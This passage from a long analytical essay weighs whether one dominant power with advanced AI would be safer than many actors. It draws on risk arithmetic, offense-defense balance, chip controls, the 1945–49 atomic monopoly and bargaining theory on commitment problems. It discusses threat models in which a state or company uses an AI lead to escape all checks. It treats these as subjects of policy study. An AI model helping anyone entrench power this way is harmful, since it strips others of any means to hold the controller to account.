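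Rivals probably would not notice a leader's progress in time to stop it. During an intelligence explosion, the leader could pull far ahead within months while its data center looked no different from outside. A rival that attacked whenever it was unsure might destroy a harmless project and start a war. Deterrence would work better if progress stayed slow enough for spies to follow and still depended on huge, vulnerable buildings.

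The plan also leaves a lot of power with a few countries. It would give China and the United States some protection from each other, but a small country outside the group would have no say in what counted as a pariah state. Its citizens might see little difference between one hegemon and two that cooperate. Still, a small country can sometimes play two powers off against each other, which it couldn't do with one.

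### What the numbers depend on

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 independent actors have very capable AI and each has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that none of them does is 0.999^100, or about 90.5%, so the yearly risk is about 9.5%. If only two actors have such AI, the risk is about 0.2%. If all 100 keep it but defenses stop 95% of their attempts, each actor's chance falls to 0.005% and the total to about 0.5%.

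The two-actor world looks safest if we ignore what the powerful might do to everyone else. If a single hegemon has the same 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, plus a 1% yearly chance of becoming abusive and impossible to remove, the total risk is about 1.1%.

| Arrangement | Risk in one year | Risk over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 actors without defenses | 9.5% | 86% |
| 100 actors, with defenses stopping 95% of attempts | 0.5% | 9.5% |
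| Two actors, leaving out abuse of power | 0.2% | 3.9% |
| One hegemon, with a 1% yearly chance of lasting abuse | 1.1% | 20% |

With these numbers, a world with a hegemon is far safer than one without defenses, but about twice as dangerous as one with good defenses. Small changes in the assumptions would reverse the second result, and nobody can estimate the numbers precisely enough to rule that out. The hegemon and the good defenses are equally safe if the hegemon's yearly chance of turning abusive is 0.4% instead of 1%, or if that chance stays at 1% but the defenses stop only 89% of attempts.

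The number of actors matters even more. With 10,000 actors instead of 100, the same defenses would leave a yearly risk of about 39%. A hundred is a plausible number if building the AI takes a government or a large company, but not if anyone can download it. Supporters of a hegemon tend to expect the cost of building such an AI to keep falling until almost anyone can afford it.

The defenses might also stop fewer attacks than expected. Suppose there are 20 possible weapons and we can reliably stop 19 of them. If attackers choose at random, the defenses stop 95% of attempts. But if attackers know which weapon works, they will all choose it, the defenses will stop nothing, and the yearly risk will go back up to 9.5%. This is the strongest point in the LessWrong argument for monopoly. It is weaker if the remaining weapon is so hard to build that few of the 100 actors could do it.

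However, the calculation understates the risk under a hegemon because it assumes that nobody escapes its control. If five secret projects did, there would be six actors and the yearly risk of catastrophe would be 0.6%, which is higher than in the defended world even before counting any abuse. The hegemon could use defenses too. But the takeover itself could also cause a catastrophic war, and a one-time 10% chance of that would be about as bad as 20 years of risk in the defended world.

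Abuse could be much more or much less likely with two powers than with one. Suppose each has a 1% yearly chance of becoming abusive. If each could always stop the other, abuse would require both to turn abusive in the same year, which has a 0.01% chance if the two are independent. But if either could commit abuse alone, the chance would be about 2%, and the two might also go to war with each other. Hendrycks and colleagues are in effect counting on the threat of sabotage to keep the world closer to the first case.

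People who agree on every probability can also disagree about the conclusion if they disagree about how bad permanent rule by an abusive hegemon would be. Someone who thinks it would be a tenth as bad as a catastrophe should count its 1% chance as a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and would then prefer the hegemon to the defended world, but someone who thinks it would be worse than a catastrophe would not. It might be worse because a civilization that lost 15% of its people might recover within a century, while a ruler with loyal AI might never lose power unless he could somehow commit in advance to giving it up.

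### Software, pathogens and drones

Much therefore depends on how well defenses can work, which varies by domain. This is usually described as the offense-defense balance, which compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to prevent the attack. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a technology useful for both attack and defense should spread freely if defenders have the advantage, but that governments should limit access if attackers have it and could cause a catastrophe.

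Software is the most hopeful case because a developer can fix a flaw once and send the repair to millions of computers. AI may also make it practical to prove mathematically that important programs are free of certain kinds of flaws. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that frequently updated software such as Chrome can be fairly resilient, but they are much more worried about power grids and water systems. The software in these systems can go without repairs for years because nobody can switch the systems off or because its developer has gone out of business. An attacker who made enough internet-connected thermostats turn on and off together might burn out transformers that take years to replace.

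A dominant power could keep hacking tools away from some attackers, but it would still have to replace old, vulnerable equipment to protect itself from the rest. Any government could start replacing that equipment now, and could also buy spare transformers for the power grid. Cybersecurity is therefore a poor reason to want a dominant power, at least if governments have a few years to prepare.

Biological attacks are much harder to defend against. A pathogen copies itself, so an attacker may need to release only a small amount, while defenders have to protect billions of people. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that many viruses still have no cure. The LessWrong post adds that an attacker could start two pandemics at once, which would cost much less than preparing for both.

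The optimistic blog post recommends testing wastewater for new diseases, cleaning indoor air with filters and ultraviolet light, and developing mRNA vaccines quickly. Clean air is especially valuable because it works against many airborne pathogens, including ones nobody has anticipated. It would help less against something like mirror bacteria if they could also spread through soil and water. If such a weapon were cheap to make, it would be hard to argue against very strict control.

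Drone warfare probably favors whoever can manufacture the most drones. An AI system might help a terrorist design an excellent drone, but he would still have to build thousands of them to defeat an army that could build millions. The commenter on LessWrong expects that other swarms could stop a hostile swarm, and according to the blog post, drones have produced a stalemate on the modern battlefield. An assassin needs only one drone to get through, and insect-sized drones would be difficult to stop. But drones don't multiply as pathogens do, so a society could survive many failures of its defenses. The greater danger may come from governments that replace human soldiers with loyal drones.

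The argument for a dominant power depends mainly on biological threats and on weapons nobody has invented yet. It would be odd to accept a permanent world ruler to prevent hacking or drone attacks, but a single uncontrollable pathogen could justify extreme measures.

### How much time would defenders have?

Defenders don't need a permanent advantage in every domain if they get the best AI early enough to prepare. One measure of how long they have is the gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind on average. Two months later, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the gap at four to eight months.

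Both estimates describe general ability and may be wrong about a particular danger. They also predate the 2026 decisions to withhold the strongest hacking models from the public. Free versions of those models might take longer to appear, but a stolen model could reach criminals within days.

A three-month lead is long enough to repair a web browser many times, but not to replace the transformers in a power grid. It is also slightly shorter than the 100 days in which vaccine researchers hope to be able to develop a vaccine against a new pathogen. Even eight months would leave little time to make the vaccine and get it to everyone. A lead of this length is therefore useful mostly for defending software, unless governments have built physical defenses beforehand.

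Faster AI progress could make this worse. The models that reached attackers after three months would be much more capable, but construction crews would have no extra time to prepare. Defenders would have better AI too, but it would help them more with designing vaccines than with installing air filters in every school.

### Could control of chips be enough?

A government may not need to dominate the world to keep dangerous AI from terrorists if it can control something the terrorists have to use. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a license that named each buyer, and buyers would have to report any resale. Inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records. The chips could also determine which country they were in by measuring how long signals took to arrive from several known places, and disable themselves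 if they had been smuggled.

Controlling chips would be a far narrower power than watching everyone all the time. A group of countries could also share it, because the supply chain already runs through several of them. But whoever controls chips can favor friends and cut off competitors, just as a hegemon could. In 2025, Buterin suggested a safeguard for use in an emergency. Large AI machines would need weekly approval from three international bodies, and the approval would cover all of the machines or none, so nobody could use it to shut down only their rivals.

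Something similar might work in biology. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that people wouldn't need to own the machines that make it. He adds that controlling materials works well against weapons that need rare ones, but not against weapons that people can make from things they already own.

Chips are rare and difficult to manufacture, so controlling them should work for a while. But it wouldn't do anything about dangerous models that people had already downloaded, and it would become less effective as algorithms improved. If the number of chips needed to train a given system halves every eight months, the rate Carlsmith used, a system that takes 10,000 chips today will take about 160 in four years. Those would fit in a single room, which would be harder for inspectors to find than a data center with 10,000 chips.

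## What did the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 achieve?

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 16, 1945, when its scientists exploded the first atomic device in New Mexico (the Trinity test), until August 29, 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. It also tried to corner the scarce supply of uranium, long before anyone proposed licensing AI chips. After the Second World War, a trust under General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, secretly controlled 97% of the world's known uranium.

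These four years are probably the best historical example of a country that had a potentially dominant technology while its main rival was still trying to build it. The United States didn't use the bomb to rule the world, but that is much less encouraging if it held back mainly because it had so few bombs.

### A very small arsenal

| Year | Official count | End-of-year estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
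| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

The two columns differ, especially for 1948, probably because they describe different months. The lower figures come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, which gives no month, but *History of the Nuclear Stockpile*, by Norris, Cochran and Arkin, dates the count of 13 to the end of June 1947. The higher figures appear in a table in Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* and in NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads*, which labels them as end-of-year counts. The United States therefore had about 50 bombs in the middle of 1948 and perhaps 110 by December. The higher figures may not be independent evidence, because each is almost exactly the average of the lower figures for that year and the next. For example, 110 is halfway between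 50 and 170.

Most of the people planning to use the bombs didn't know how few there were. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) says that in January 1946 military planners wrote a war plan that assumed 196 bombs, when the country had about seven. President Truman learned the true size of the stockpile in 1947, and someone who was there recalled that he "looked grim and gray". American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) says that the armed forces thought they needed about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union.

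Congress knew even less about the stockpile. In a 1949 speech quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), Senator Brien McMahon complained that only a few officials and officers could say whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. McMahon was the main author of the law that had put the bombs under civilian control. Secrecy made the bombs hard for legislators to oversee and hard for the air force to use. It might also make a withheld AI model hard for legislators to oversee.

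The bombs also took a lot of work to prepare. The Mark III, a main model of the period, was heavy, awkwardly shaped and slow to assemble. Many of the people who had assembled the wartime bombs had returned to civilian life, so in 1946 the army began training about a hundred officers and men to replace them, partly from manuals. At one point the trainees used gasoline to try to loosen blocks of high explosive that were stuck together, and an expert evacuated the building because the mixture could have exploded at a slight knock. By the end of June 1947, after nine months of training, the unit still hadn't carried out a full trial assembly, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Defense's Nuclear Agency 1947-1997*.

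The United States was also short of aircraft that could carry an atomic bomb. In 1947 the Strategic Air Command, which was responsible for long-range bombing, had only 22, according to *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026). Some targets were so far away that the crews would not have had enough fuel to return. They might also have had trouble finding the targets, because the United States had no agents inside the Soviet Union and got much of its information from interviews with former soldiers who had fought there.

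### Was this ever a decisive advantage?

The United States doesn't seem to have had a decisive strategic advantage at any time during the monopoly. In 1947 the air force drew up a plan called Broiler, which would have dropped 34 bombs on 24 Soviet cities and then repeated the attack if necessary. The planners assumed they would have at least 100 bombs, about twice as many as existed the following June.

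Many of the bombers wouldn't have come back. In early 1950, Pentagon analysts studying a later plan estimated that Soviet defenses would destroy half the force in a daylight raid and a third in a night raid. At the night-raid rate, six or seven of the 22 planes of 1947 would have remained after three raids.

Even a successful bombing campaign might not have won a war with the Soviet Union. An American study in 1949 estimated that a plan to drop 147 bombs on 70 cities would destroy only 30 to 40% of Soviet industry. The bombing would also have killed a huge number of people. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could probably have occupied much of Western Europe. By 1948 it had 175 divisions, though many were under strength, while the United States and its European allies had fewer than 20.

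But the shortages were partly a choice. The armed forces asked for $29 billion for the 1950 budget year, and Truman proposed less than half of that because he feared a larger budget would look like preparation for war and provoke the Soviets. The official stockpile grew from 13 bombs to 170 in two years, and the first mass-produced bomb went into production in March 1949, five months before the Soviet test. If the government had kept up its wartime effort, it might have had several hundred usable bombs well before the monopoly ended.

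The American experience is therefore good evidence that a technical lead doesn't automatically give a country military dominance. It is weaker evidence about what a government could achieve if it wanted to dominate and was willing to pay for it.

### Using the bomb to bargain

Some American officials hoped the bomb would give the United States leverage in negotiations without having to be used. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, thought the United States might demand more freedom inside the Soviet Union in return for information about atomic energy. In September 1945, Secretary of State James Byrnes reportedly warned the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket if Molotov didn't stop stalling.

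The threat, or joke, achieved nothing. Byrnes had expected the bomb to strengthen his position, but by December he had decided it wasn't helping and was willing to offer international control instead. The Soviet Union kept its armies in Eastern Europe and installed governments loyal to Moscow, despite American complaints about Poland and Romania. Communists took over Czechoslovakia in February 1948, while the United States was still the only country with the bomb.

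In June 1948, Stalin blocked the roads and railways to the western half of Berlin, which American, British and French troops occupied. The city was deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. Truman supplied West Berlin by air and moved B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, though the planes he sent couldn't carry atomic bombs. The airlift made an atomic attack harder, because it used many of the cargo planes needed to take the bombs overseas. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949.

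It's hard to tell how much the bomb contributed to this. The Soviets didn't shoot down the transport planes, perhaps because they feared an atomic war, but they might have wanted to avoid any war with the United States so soon after losing more than 20 million people. American military leaders generally believed that the Soviet Union wanted to avoid a fight. Nobody can show that the bomb prevented a Soviet invasion of Western Europe either, but it probably did reassure the Western Europeans, and it allowed the Americans to send most of their soldiers home.

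The monopoly achieved so little in Eastern Europe partly because the threat was out of proportion to the dispute. Stalin could reasonably doubt that Truman would destroy Moscow over an election in Poland, particularly when the Soviet army could respond by marching west. Zaidi and Dafoe also report that Stalin didn't seem to fear the bomb much and thought he could catch up or compensate with larger conventional forces.

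The monopoly also encouraged other countries to build their own bombs. The Soviet Union sped up its bomb project after Hiroshima, and Britain, a close American ally, restarted its own.

### The case for striking first

Several prominent Americans wanted to use force before the Soviets had a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe name the generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay, and several journalists and authors. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that the United States would bomb the Soviet Union's atomic facilities unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. Supporters of force argued that two hostile powers with atomic bombs would eventually fight, and that a war while only one had the bomb would kill far fewer people.

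The philosopher Bertrand Russell is the best-known supporter of this argument, partly because he had been a pacifist, but the evidence about his exact position is mixed. An audience member at one of his speeches recalled him saying that America should launch a nuclear attack before the Soviets had the bomb. Russell's broader plan was to threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control. In a 1959 BBC interview, he agreed that he had once supported this. He said he had hoped the Russians would give way without a war, but that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out.

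People often mention the mathematician John von Neumann, who helped design the bomb, alongside Russell. According to his 1957 obituary in *Life* magazine, the source of his most famous remark on the subject, he was saying in 1950 that if others wanted to bomb the Soviets tomorrow, he would ask why not today. This is a journalist's report of his conversation. The Soviets had also tested their own bomb by 1950, so the remark isn't evidence that he called for an attack during the monopoly.

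The United States had strong military reasons not to attack the Soviet Union. American planners didn't know where many Soviet atomic facilities were, and a limited strike would probably have started a general war. Zaidi and Dafoe think the Soviets would have occupied Europe and parts of Asia for at least a year. They estimate that the war would have killed millions of Soviet citizens and hundreds of thousands, if not millions, of people in allied countries, though they admit they have no clear source for these numbers.

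Some policymakers also thought that starting a war was contrary to American principles, and a tired public wanted its soldiers home. Many officials believed that alliances and economic aid could contain the Soviet Union without a war. Public support for a preventive war grew noticeably only after 1950, when the Soviets could have begun to retaliate with their own atomic bombs.

American ignorance of the Soviet program may also have helped to keep the peace. American leaders were so confident of a long lead that many opposed a program to detect Soviet tests. If they had known how close the Soviets were to a bomb, and which sites to strike, Zaidi and Dafoe think a preventive strike would have become a more realistic option. This complicates the case for having rivals monitor each other's AI projects, because accurate information can lead to war as well as help prevent it.

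### Three plans for international control

The United States offered to give up its monopoly. In March 1946 a State Department committee published the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, had mostly written. The consultants thought that inspectors alone couldn't stop countries from secretly making bombs, because bombs and power stations could use much of the same material and equipment.

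The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The authority would own all the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant, while countries could do safer work under license. This would make cheating easier to recognize, since inspectors who found a government running its own uranium plant wouldn't have to work out what the plant was for. The authority would also spread its plants across many countries, so that if the agreement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil, no country would have a large head start.

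The plan had a serious technical weakness. The consultants hoped that the authority could "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in something that would make it unsuitable for bombs. They admitted in their report that this wasn't foolproof, and other scientists soon criticized it as impractical. The consultants also didn't say what would happen to the existing American bombs, which some people wanted to destroy and others wanted to give to the United Nations.

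Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal in June 1946. Baruch kept the proposed international authority but left most mining and refining to private companies. He added "swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including an atomic attack, and no country could veto the punishment in the UN Security Council. The plan would begin with a survey of Soviet resources and end with the United States giving up its bombs.

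Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later by proposing almost the opposite sequence. Every country would promise not to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy any it had within three months. Each would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's history notes that the proposal did not provide for inspections. The Americans would therefore have given up their bombs without being able to tell whether the Soviets were building some.

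Baruch spent much of his effort fighting the veto, although several critics thought it hardly mattered. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war whether or not the Security Council approved. Wallace also saw why Stalin might object to the first step. Baruch wanted the Soviets to reveal their uranium supplies and the state of their research before the Americans gave up anything important, and those secrets were all the Soviets had to bargain with. In December, ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which effectively ended its chances.

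Historians disagree about whether any deal was possible. Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would have failed for several independent reasons, even with better diplomacy. Stalin was determined after August 1945 to have a bomb, and he didn't want foreign inspectors in his country. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his bomb. Many American leaders weren't willing to give up theirs either. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it which Soviet sites to bomb, a trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

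The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's history puts more of the blame on events in 1946. It says agreement became impossible because the American government kept changing its mind, Wallace attacked the plan in public and the Soviets were deeply suspicious. Historians also disagree about Baruch's motives. Some think he wanted a tougher plan with his own name on it, while at least one thinks he designed the plan as propaganda. Another historian has speculated that if Stalin had died in the fall of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

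The evidence about Stalin makes the pessimistic view more likely to be right. But the Americans never offered to disarm early, so nobody knows how he would have responded to a more generous plan. Truman could hardly have made such an offer without better protection against Soviet cheating.

### How long would the monopoly last?

American policy depended heavily on when the Soviets would get the bomb. The historian Michael Gordin collected the main forecasts in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, and some of them appear below.

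| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | About 1951 |
| General Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps after 1970 |
| CIA | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |

Those estimates were all too late, but a few people had expected the Soviets to be faster. In September 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. Senator Arthur Vandenberg guessed in December 1945 that the Soviets might need only two years, but he soon raised his estimate to five.

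Groves had more secret information than anyone else, yet his forecast was among the worst. He knew the Soviets were short of uranium and that the war had ruined much of their industry. These problems did slow them down more than the physics did. But Groves had assumed a normal economy, whereas Stalin could take what he needed from hungry civilians, strip factories from occupied countries and send prospectors across Central Asia. The search also showed that uranium was much more common than people had thought. Groves also seems to have ignored espionage, although he knew the most about it.

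Gordin thinks the physicists came closer partly by luck. They paid more attention to the science, the part of the project Stalin couldn't speed up by terror. Many forecasters also failed to say what they meant by "having the bomb", which could be anything from a working reactor to a fleet of bombers that could reach Chicago. This let people predict in 1945 that a Soviet bomb was five years away, and make the same prediction in 1948.

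### How similar is AI?

Atomic bombs were much more visible than a powerful AI system would be. The world learned about them from the destruction of Hiroshima, and American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the first Soviet test within days. A company that trained a far better AI system would leave no such trace. An AI monopoly could therefore begin before rivals knew about it, and end before the leader realized it had a competitor. But companies want to sell their systems, so outsiders can learn a great deal about the ones they release.

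Stealing an AI model would also save a rival more time than stealing the bomb's secrets saved the Soviets. Soviet spies obtained detailed information about the American bomb, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 translated copies of a report that the US government had published. Groves later cut a passage about an unexpected problem with the American reactors, which drew the Soviets' attention to the problem when they compared the two editions. Even with this help, the Soviets needed four years to obtain the uranium and build the plants. A thief who copied an AI model would have the finished product and would need only enough chips to run it.

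Speed of deployment, however, might favor the leader in AI. The Americans had to make each bomb, train people to assemble it and find a plane to carry it. A company with enough chips could run thousands of copies of a new AI system almost immediately. This would remove one of the main reasons the United States couldn't exploit its monopoly, at least for cyberattacks and strategic advice.

AI could also be more useful than the bomb for coercion, because its controller would have options between doing nothing and destroying a city. It could disrupt a rival's ports for an afternoon, influence a vote or offer to repair a friendly government's computers. Stalin could doubt that Truman would start an atomic war over Poland, but a small country might believe a threat to shut down its banks.

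The biggest difference between the atomic monopoly and a lead in AI may be that an atomic bomb can't help anyone design a better bomb. If AI speeds up AI research, a leader might pull away from its rivals. If it doesn't, they might catch up as the Soviets did, and probably sooner. The American arsenal grew to more than 12,000 weapons by 1959, but each extra weapon added less power once the Soviets could retaliate. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI would similarly stop giving a country more power.

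Finally, the US government owned its bombs, while private companies own the leading AI systems. Truman didn't need a company's permission to use the bomb or to offer it to the United Nations. A president today would have to buy, regulate or seize an equivalent AI system. Several companies have systems of similar ability, so nobody yet has a monopoly like Truman's. An international authority like the one in the Acheson-Lilienthal plan would also be harder to create for AI, because it would have to take over some of the most valuable companies in the world. In 1946 there was hardly any civilian atomic industry to take over, yet Baruch still insisted on leaving most of the mining to private business.

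### What still applies

The failed forecasts are probably the most useful part of this history for AI. They should have been much easier than predictions about AI, because they concerned one country and one weapon that the forecasters already knew how to build. A government or company that plans to use a lead for safety work should therefore assume that the lead may be shorter than its best-informed people expect. Controlling a scarce material can still delay a rival, as the uranium shortage delayed the Soviets, but the delay may end without warning.

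American restraint in the 1940s is a poor guide to what the controller of a much more capable AI system would do, even if that controller were just as democratic. Truman and many of his advisers had real moral objections to starting a war. But they also had few bombs, poor maps and a public that wanted peace, so they never had the chance of an easy victory that the controller of such an AI system might have.

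A dispute like the one between Baruch and Gromyko would also be hard to avoid with AI. The United States wanted proof that the Soviets weren't building a bomb before it gave up its own, while the Soviets had no guarantee that the Americans would ever disarm. An AI verifier might eventually show a weaker country that its rival was keeping to each stage of an agreement, but it couldn't show that the rival would still be willing to disarm at the final stage.

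## Can a leading power credibly promise to give up its advantage?

A country or company with a large lead in AI might promise to keep the lead only until careless developers no longer threaten everyone, and then to share control. If outsiders could rely on that promise, they would have much less reason to fear entrenchment. But they have to decide while they can still resist whether to trust it, because once the leader is far ahead, they may have no way to make it keep its word.

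Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later have both the power and the incentive to break its promise. Two businesses can avoid the problem by signing a contract that a court will enforce. No court can enforce a contract against a great power, and a company with a decisive strategic advantage might be able to ignore courts too.

### What a promise is worth

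Suppose a leader and its rival want to divide a prize worth 100, which stands for everything they both hope to control. If the rival resists now, it has a 40% chance of winning the whole prize, and the fight costs it 10, so resisting is worth 30. After the leader pulls ahead, the rival's chance falls to 10% and resisting is worth nothing. The leader asks the rival to wait and promises it 40 later. If a fight would also cost the leader 10, these are the possible results:

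| What happens | Value to the rival | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| The rival resists now | 30 | 50 |
| The rival waits and the leader keeps its promise | 40 | 60 |
| The rival waits and the leader breaks its promise | 0 | 100 |

Both sides do better if the leader keeps its promise than if they fight. But when the time comes to keep it, the leader can gain another 40 by refusing. If the rival thinks there is a 60% chance that the leader will keep the promise, waiting is worth only 24 to the rival, so it should resist. It should wait only if it puts that chance at 75% or higher.

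The leader could offer more. If it promised 60, accepting would be better for the rival than resisting, as long as the rival was at least 50% confident that the leader would keep its promise. But the leader would then gain 60 by breaking the promise, so the rival would have more reason to doubt it.

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) showed how this problem can cause a war even when each state knows exactly how strong the other is and what it wants. In his model, two states bargain year after year while one of them grows stronger. The rising state can offer its rival the whole prize this year, but that may not make up for the worse terms the rival will get in later years. If the expected loss of power is large enough compared with the losses from fighting, the declining state attacks to avoid having to accept those terms, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked itself.

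Fearon's example is Russia before the First World War. Germany and Austria feared Russia's growing army, and Russia might have liked to promise that it wouldn't push too hard in the Balkans. Fearon thinks such a deal would have been "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". Fear of Russia's growth made Germany much more willing to risk war, though it probably wasn't the war's only cause.

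In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) found the same mechanism in several kinds of conflict, including coups and civil wars, so it could apply to a president or a company as well as to a foreign power. He also showed that if both sides care enough about the future, war follows when Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the shift in the chance of winning and d is the fraction of the prize that fighting destroys. If fighting destroys a fifth of the prize, a shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough, and the shift in the example above is 30 points.

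People often keep promises because they will need each other's trust again. Fearon's example of two gunslingers suggests why that incentive may not help here. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Expecting to meet again doesn't deter either of them from shooting, because the victim couldn't punish the shooter afterward. A rival that had permanently lost the ability to resist would similarly be unable to punish a leading power for breaking its promise.

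The theory seems to predict more wars than happen. Frendem, Joseph and Spaniel (2025), in *Explaining peace during long and rapid power shifts*, point out that rapid shifts in power often stay peaceful. They suggest that the declining side can use the threat of war to get a "grand bargain" that stops the shift. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, studied the problem with a laboratory game in which a rising player made offers and a declining player could accept them or fight. The players fought less often when the rising player could commit to an offer, when the shift was smaller, and when they could communicate or played repeatedly. These results fit the theory fairly well, though national survival was not at stake in the game.

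*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, argues that commitment problems add to a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. A possible grand bargain makes this less certain. But a bargain to prevent the shift in power has to be made before the shift happens, and a rival might not notice an intelligence explosion in time to make threats.

### Handing over power early

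The leader could give the rival something now instead of asking for trust. Fearon mentioned this possibility, and Chadefaux (2011) developed it in *Bargaining over power*. In his basic model, war never happens if the two sides can bargain over the sources of their power as well as over the prize.

The leader has to hand over things that would help the rival defend itself later. The leader could take back 30 in cash once it was strong enough, but chips and technical help might let the rival defend whatever it had. Suppose this help kept the rival's later chance of winning at 25% instead of letting it fall to 10%. The rival could then get 15 by resisting even if the leader broke its promise, so it would need to be only 60% confident that the leader would keep it. If the rival's chance stayed at 40%, it wouldn't need to trust the leader at all.

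Chadefaux gives the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as an example. The United States had announced that it would build a navy "second to none", and its economy was strong enough for it to overtake Britain's fleet. Instead, it agreed to limits and destroyed 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. This is encouraging because a rising power gave up future superiority. But scrapped battleships would have taken years to replace, and rivals would probably have noticed, whereas a controller that deleted an AI model might have a hidden copy.

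Chadefaux also cites the European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany and four other countries founded in 1951. A shared authority supervised two industries that any war would depend on, while Germany's economy was free to grow. The authority could fine a government but had no army to make it pay. Chadefaux argues that its monitoring alone would still have given the members early warning of a violation. The closest equivalent for AI might be joint supervision of the largest data centers, although a warning would be useful only if the other members could still act on it.

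Some deals between powers have harmed other countries. When Russia's victories over Turkey alarmed Austria and Prussia, the three powers restored the balance between them in 1772 by each taking part of Poland. Two AI powers could similarly gain each other's trust by granting each other influence over countries that had no say in the agreement.

Chadefaux also explains when this approach may fail. Some capabilities can't be divided, like a country's first nuclear weapon, so the leader can offer only too much or too little. Others, such as experience, are hard to transfer. AI has both problems. A copy of the leader's best model would give the rival most of the leader's current capability at once, but the leader would still have its research team and might build something much better within months. Chips are easier to divide. For example, a leader could place a third of its new chips in the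 rival's territory every year.

The most serious objection is that handing over power early also ends the lead. If the leader wanted the lead because its rival was careless about safety, giving the rival better AI could cause the accident the leader feared. Giving the rival a share in decisions about the most powerful systems, but not the systems themselves, would be safer. But that protects the rival only as long as the leader respects its vote.

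### Binding the leader

Powerful countries sometimes accept rules that they could probably break. In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist John Ikenberry studied how the winners of major wars built new international orders in 1815, 1919 and 1945. He argued that a winner may choose to restrain itself through institutions so that weaker countries have less reason to fear domination and are more willing to cooperate. The winner gives up some freedom in return for an order that is easier to maintain and may outlast its own superiority. He thought democracies could promise restraint more convincingly because foreigners can watch their debates and lobby their officials.

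The United States after 1945 is his best case. It tied itself to its allies through NATO and financial institutions in which they had votes, and most of them stayed loyal for decades. But it didn't always follow the rules. In 1971, without consulting the allies, President Nixon stopped exchanging foreign governments' dollars for gold, which had been a central part of the financial system.

Ikenberry's argument also depends on the winner needing help. After 1945 the United States wanted bases, trade and soldiers from other countries, especially to counter the Soviet Union. A controller with millions of AI workers and loyal robots might need very little from anyone. It could still value other people's consent for its own sake, but it would lose the practical reason for restraint that Ikenberry describes.

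A leader can bind itself more directly by giving the rival a hostage. Medieval kings sometimes sent their sons to live with a rival, who could harm them if the king broke a treaty. In the worked example, the leader gains 40 by breaking its promise, so it would have to leave something worth more than 40 within the rival's reach. It might put data centers it couldn't easily replace on the rival's soil. But the hostage has to stay vulnerable after the leader becomes far stronger. If the leader could defend the data centers from a distance, or replace them in a few weeks, they would no longer guarantee its promise.

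Three governments could each hold part of a code that the leader's most powerful systems need in order to run. Any of them could then stop the leader from using those systems to break the agreement. But the leader would no longer need their permission if it could train an equally good system that ran without the code. The code would therefore have to control the chips as well as the model, and other governments would have to be fairly sure that the leader had no secret supply of chips.

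Expiry dates help when the leader depends on someone else to renew its authority. A law might let a government run all advanced AI development for two years and require a new vote after that. Powell notes that one Congress can't bind the next, so a later Congress could repeal the deadline. If the government carried on after the two years without a new vote, people would still need some way to stop it.

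All these devices can work for a leader of moderate strength. If a company could make an extra $40 billion by breaking an agreement but would lose $60 billion when its partners cut off its chip supply, it has a good reason to keep its word. The problem arises when a leader has such a large advantage that it can escape every penalty.

### An AI system that keeps the promise

AI might offer a different kind of guarantee. The leader and its rival could write an agreement and build an AI system that would carry it out even if the leader later changed its mind.

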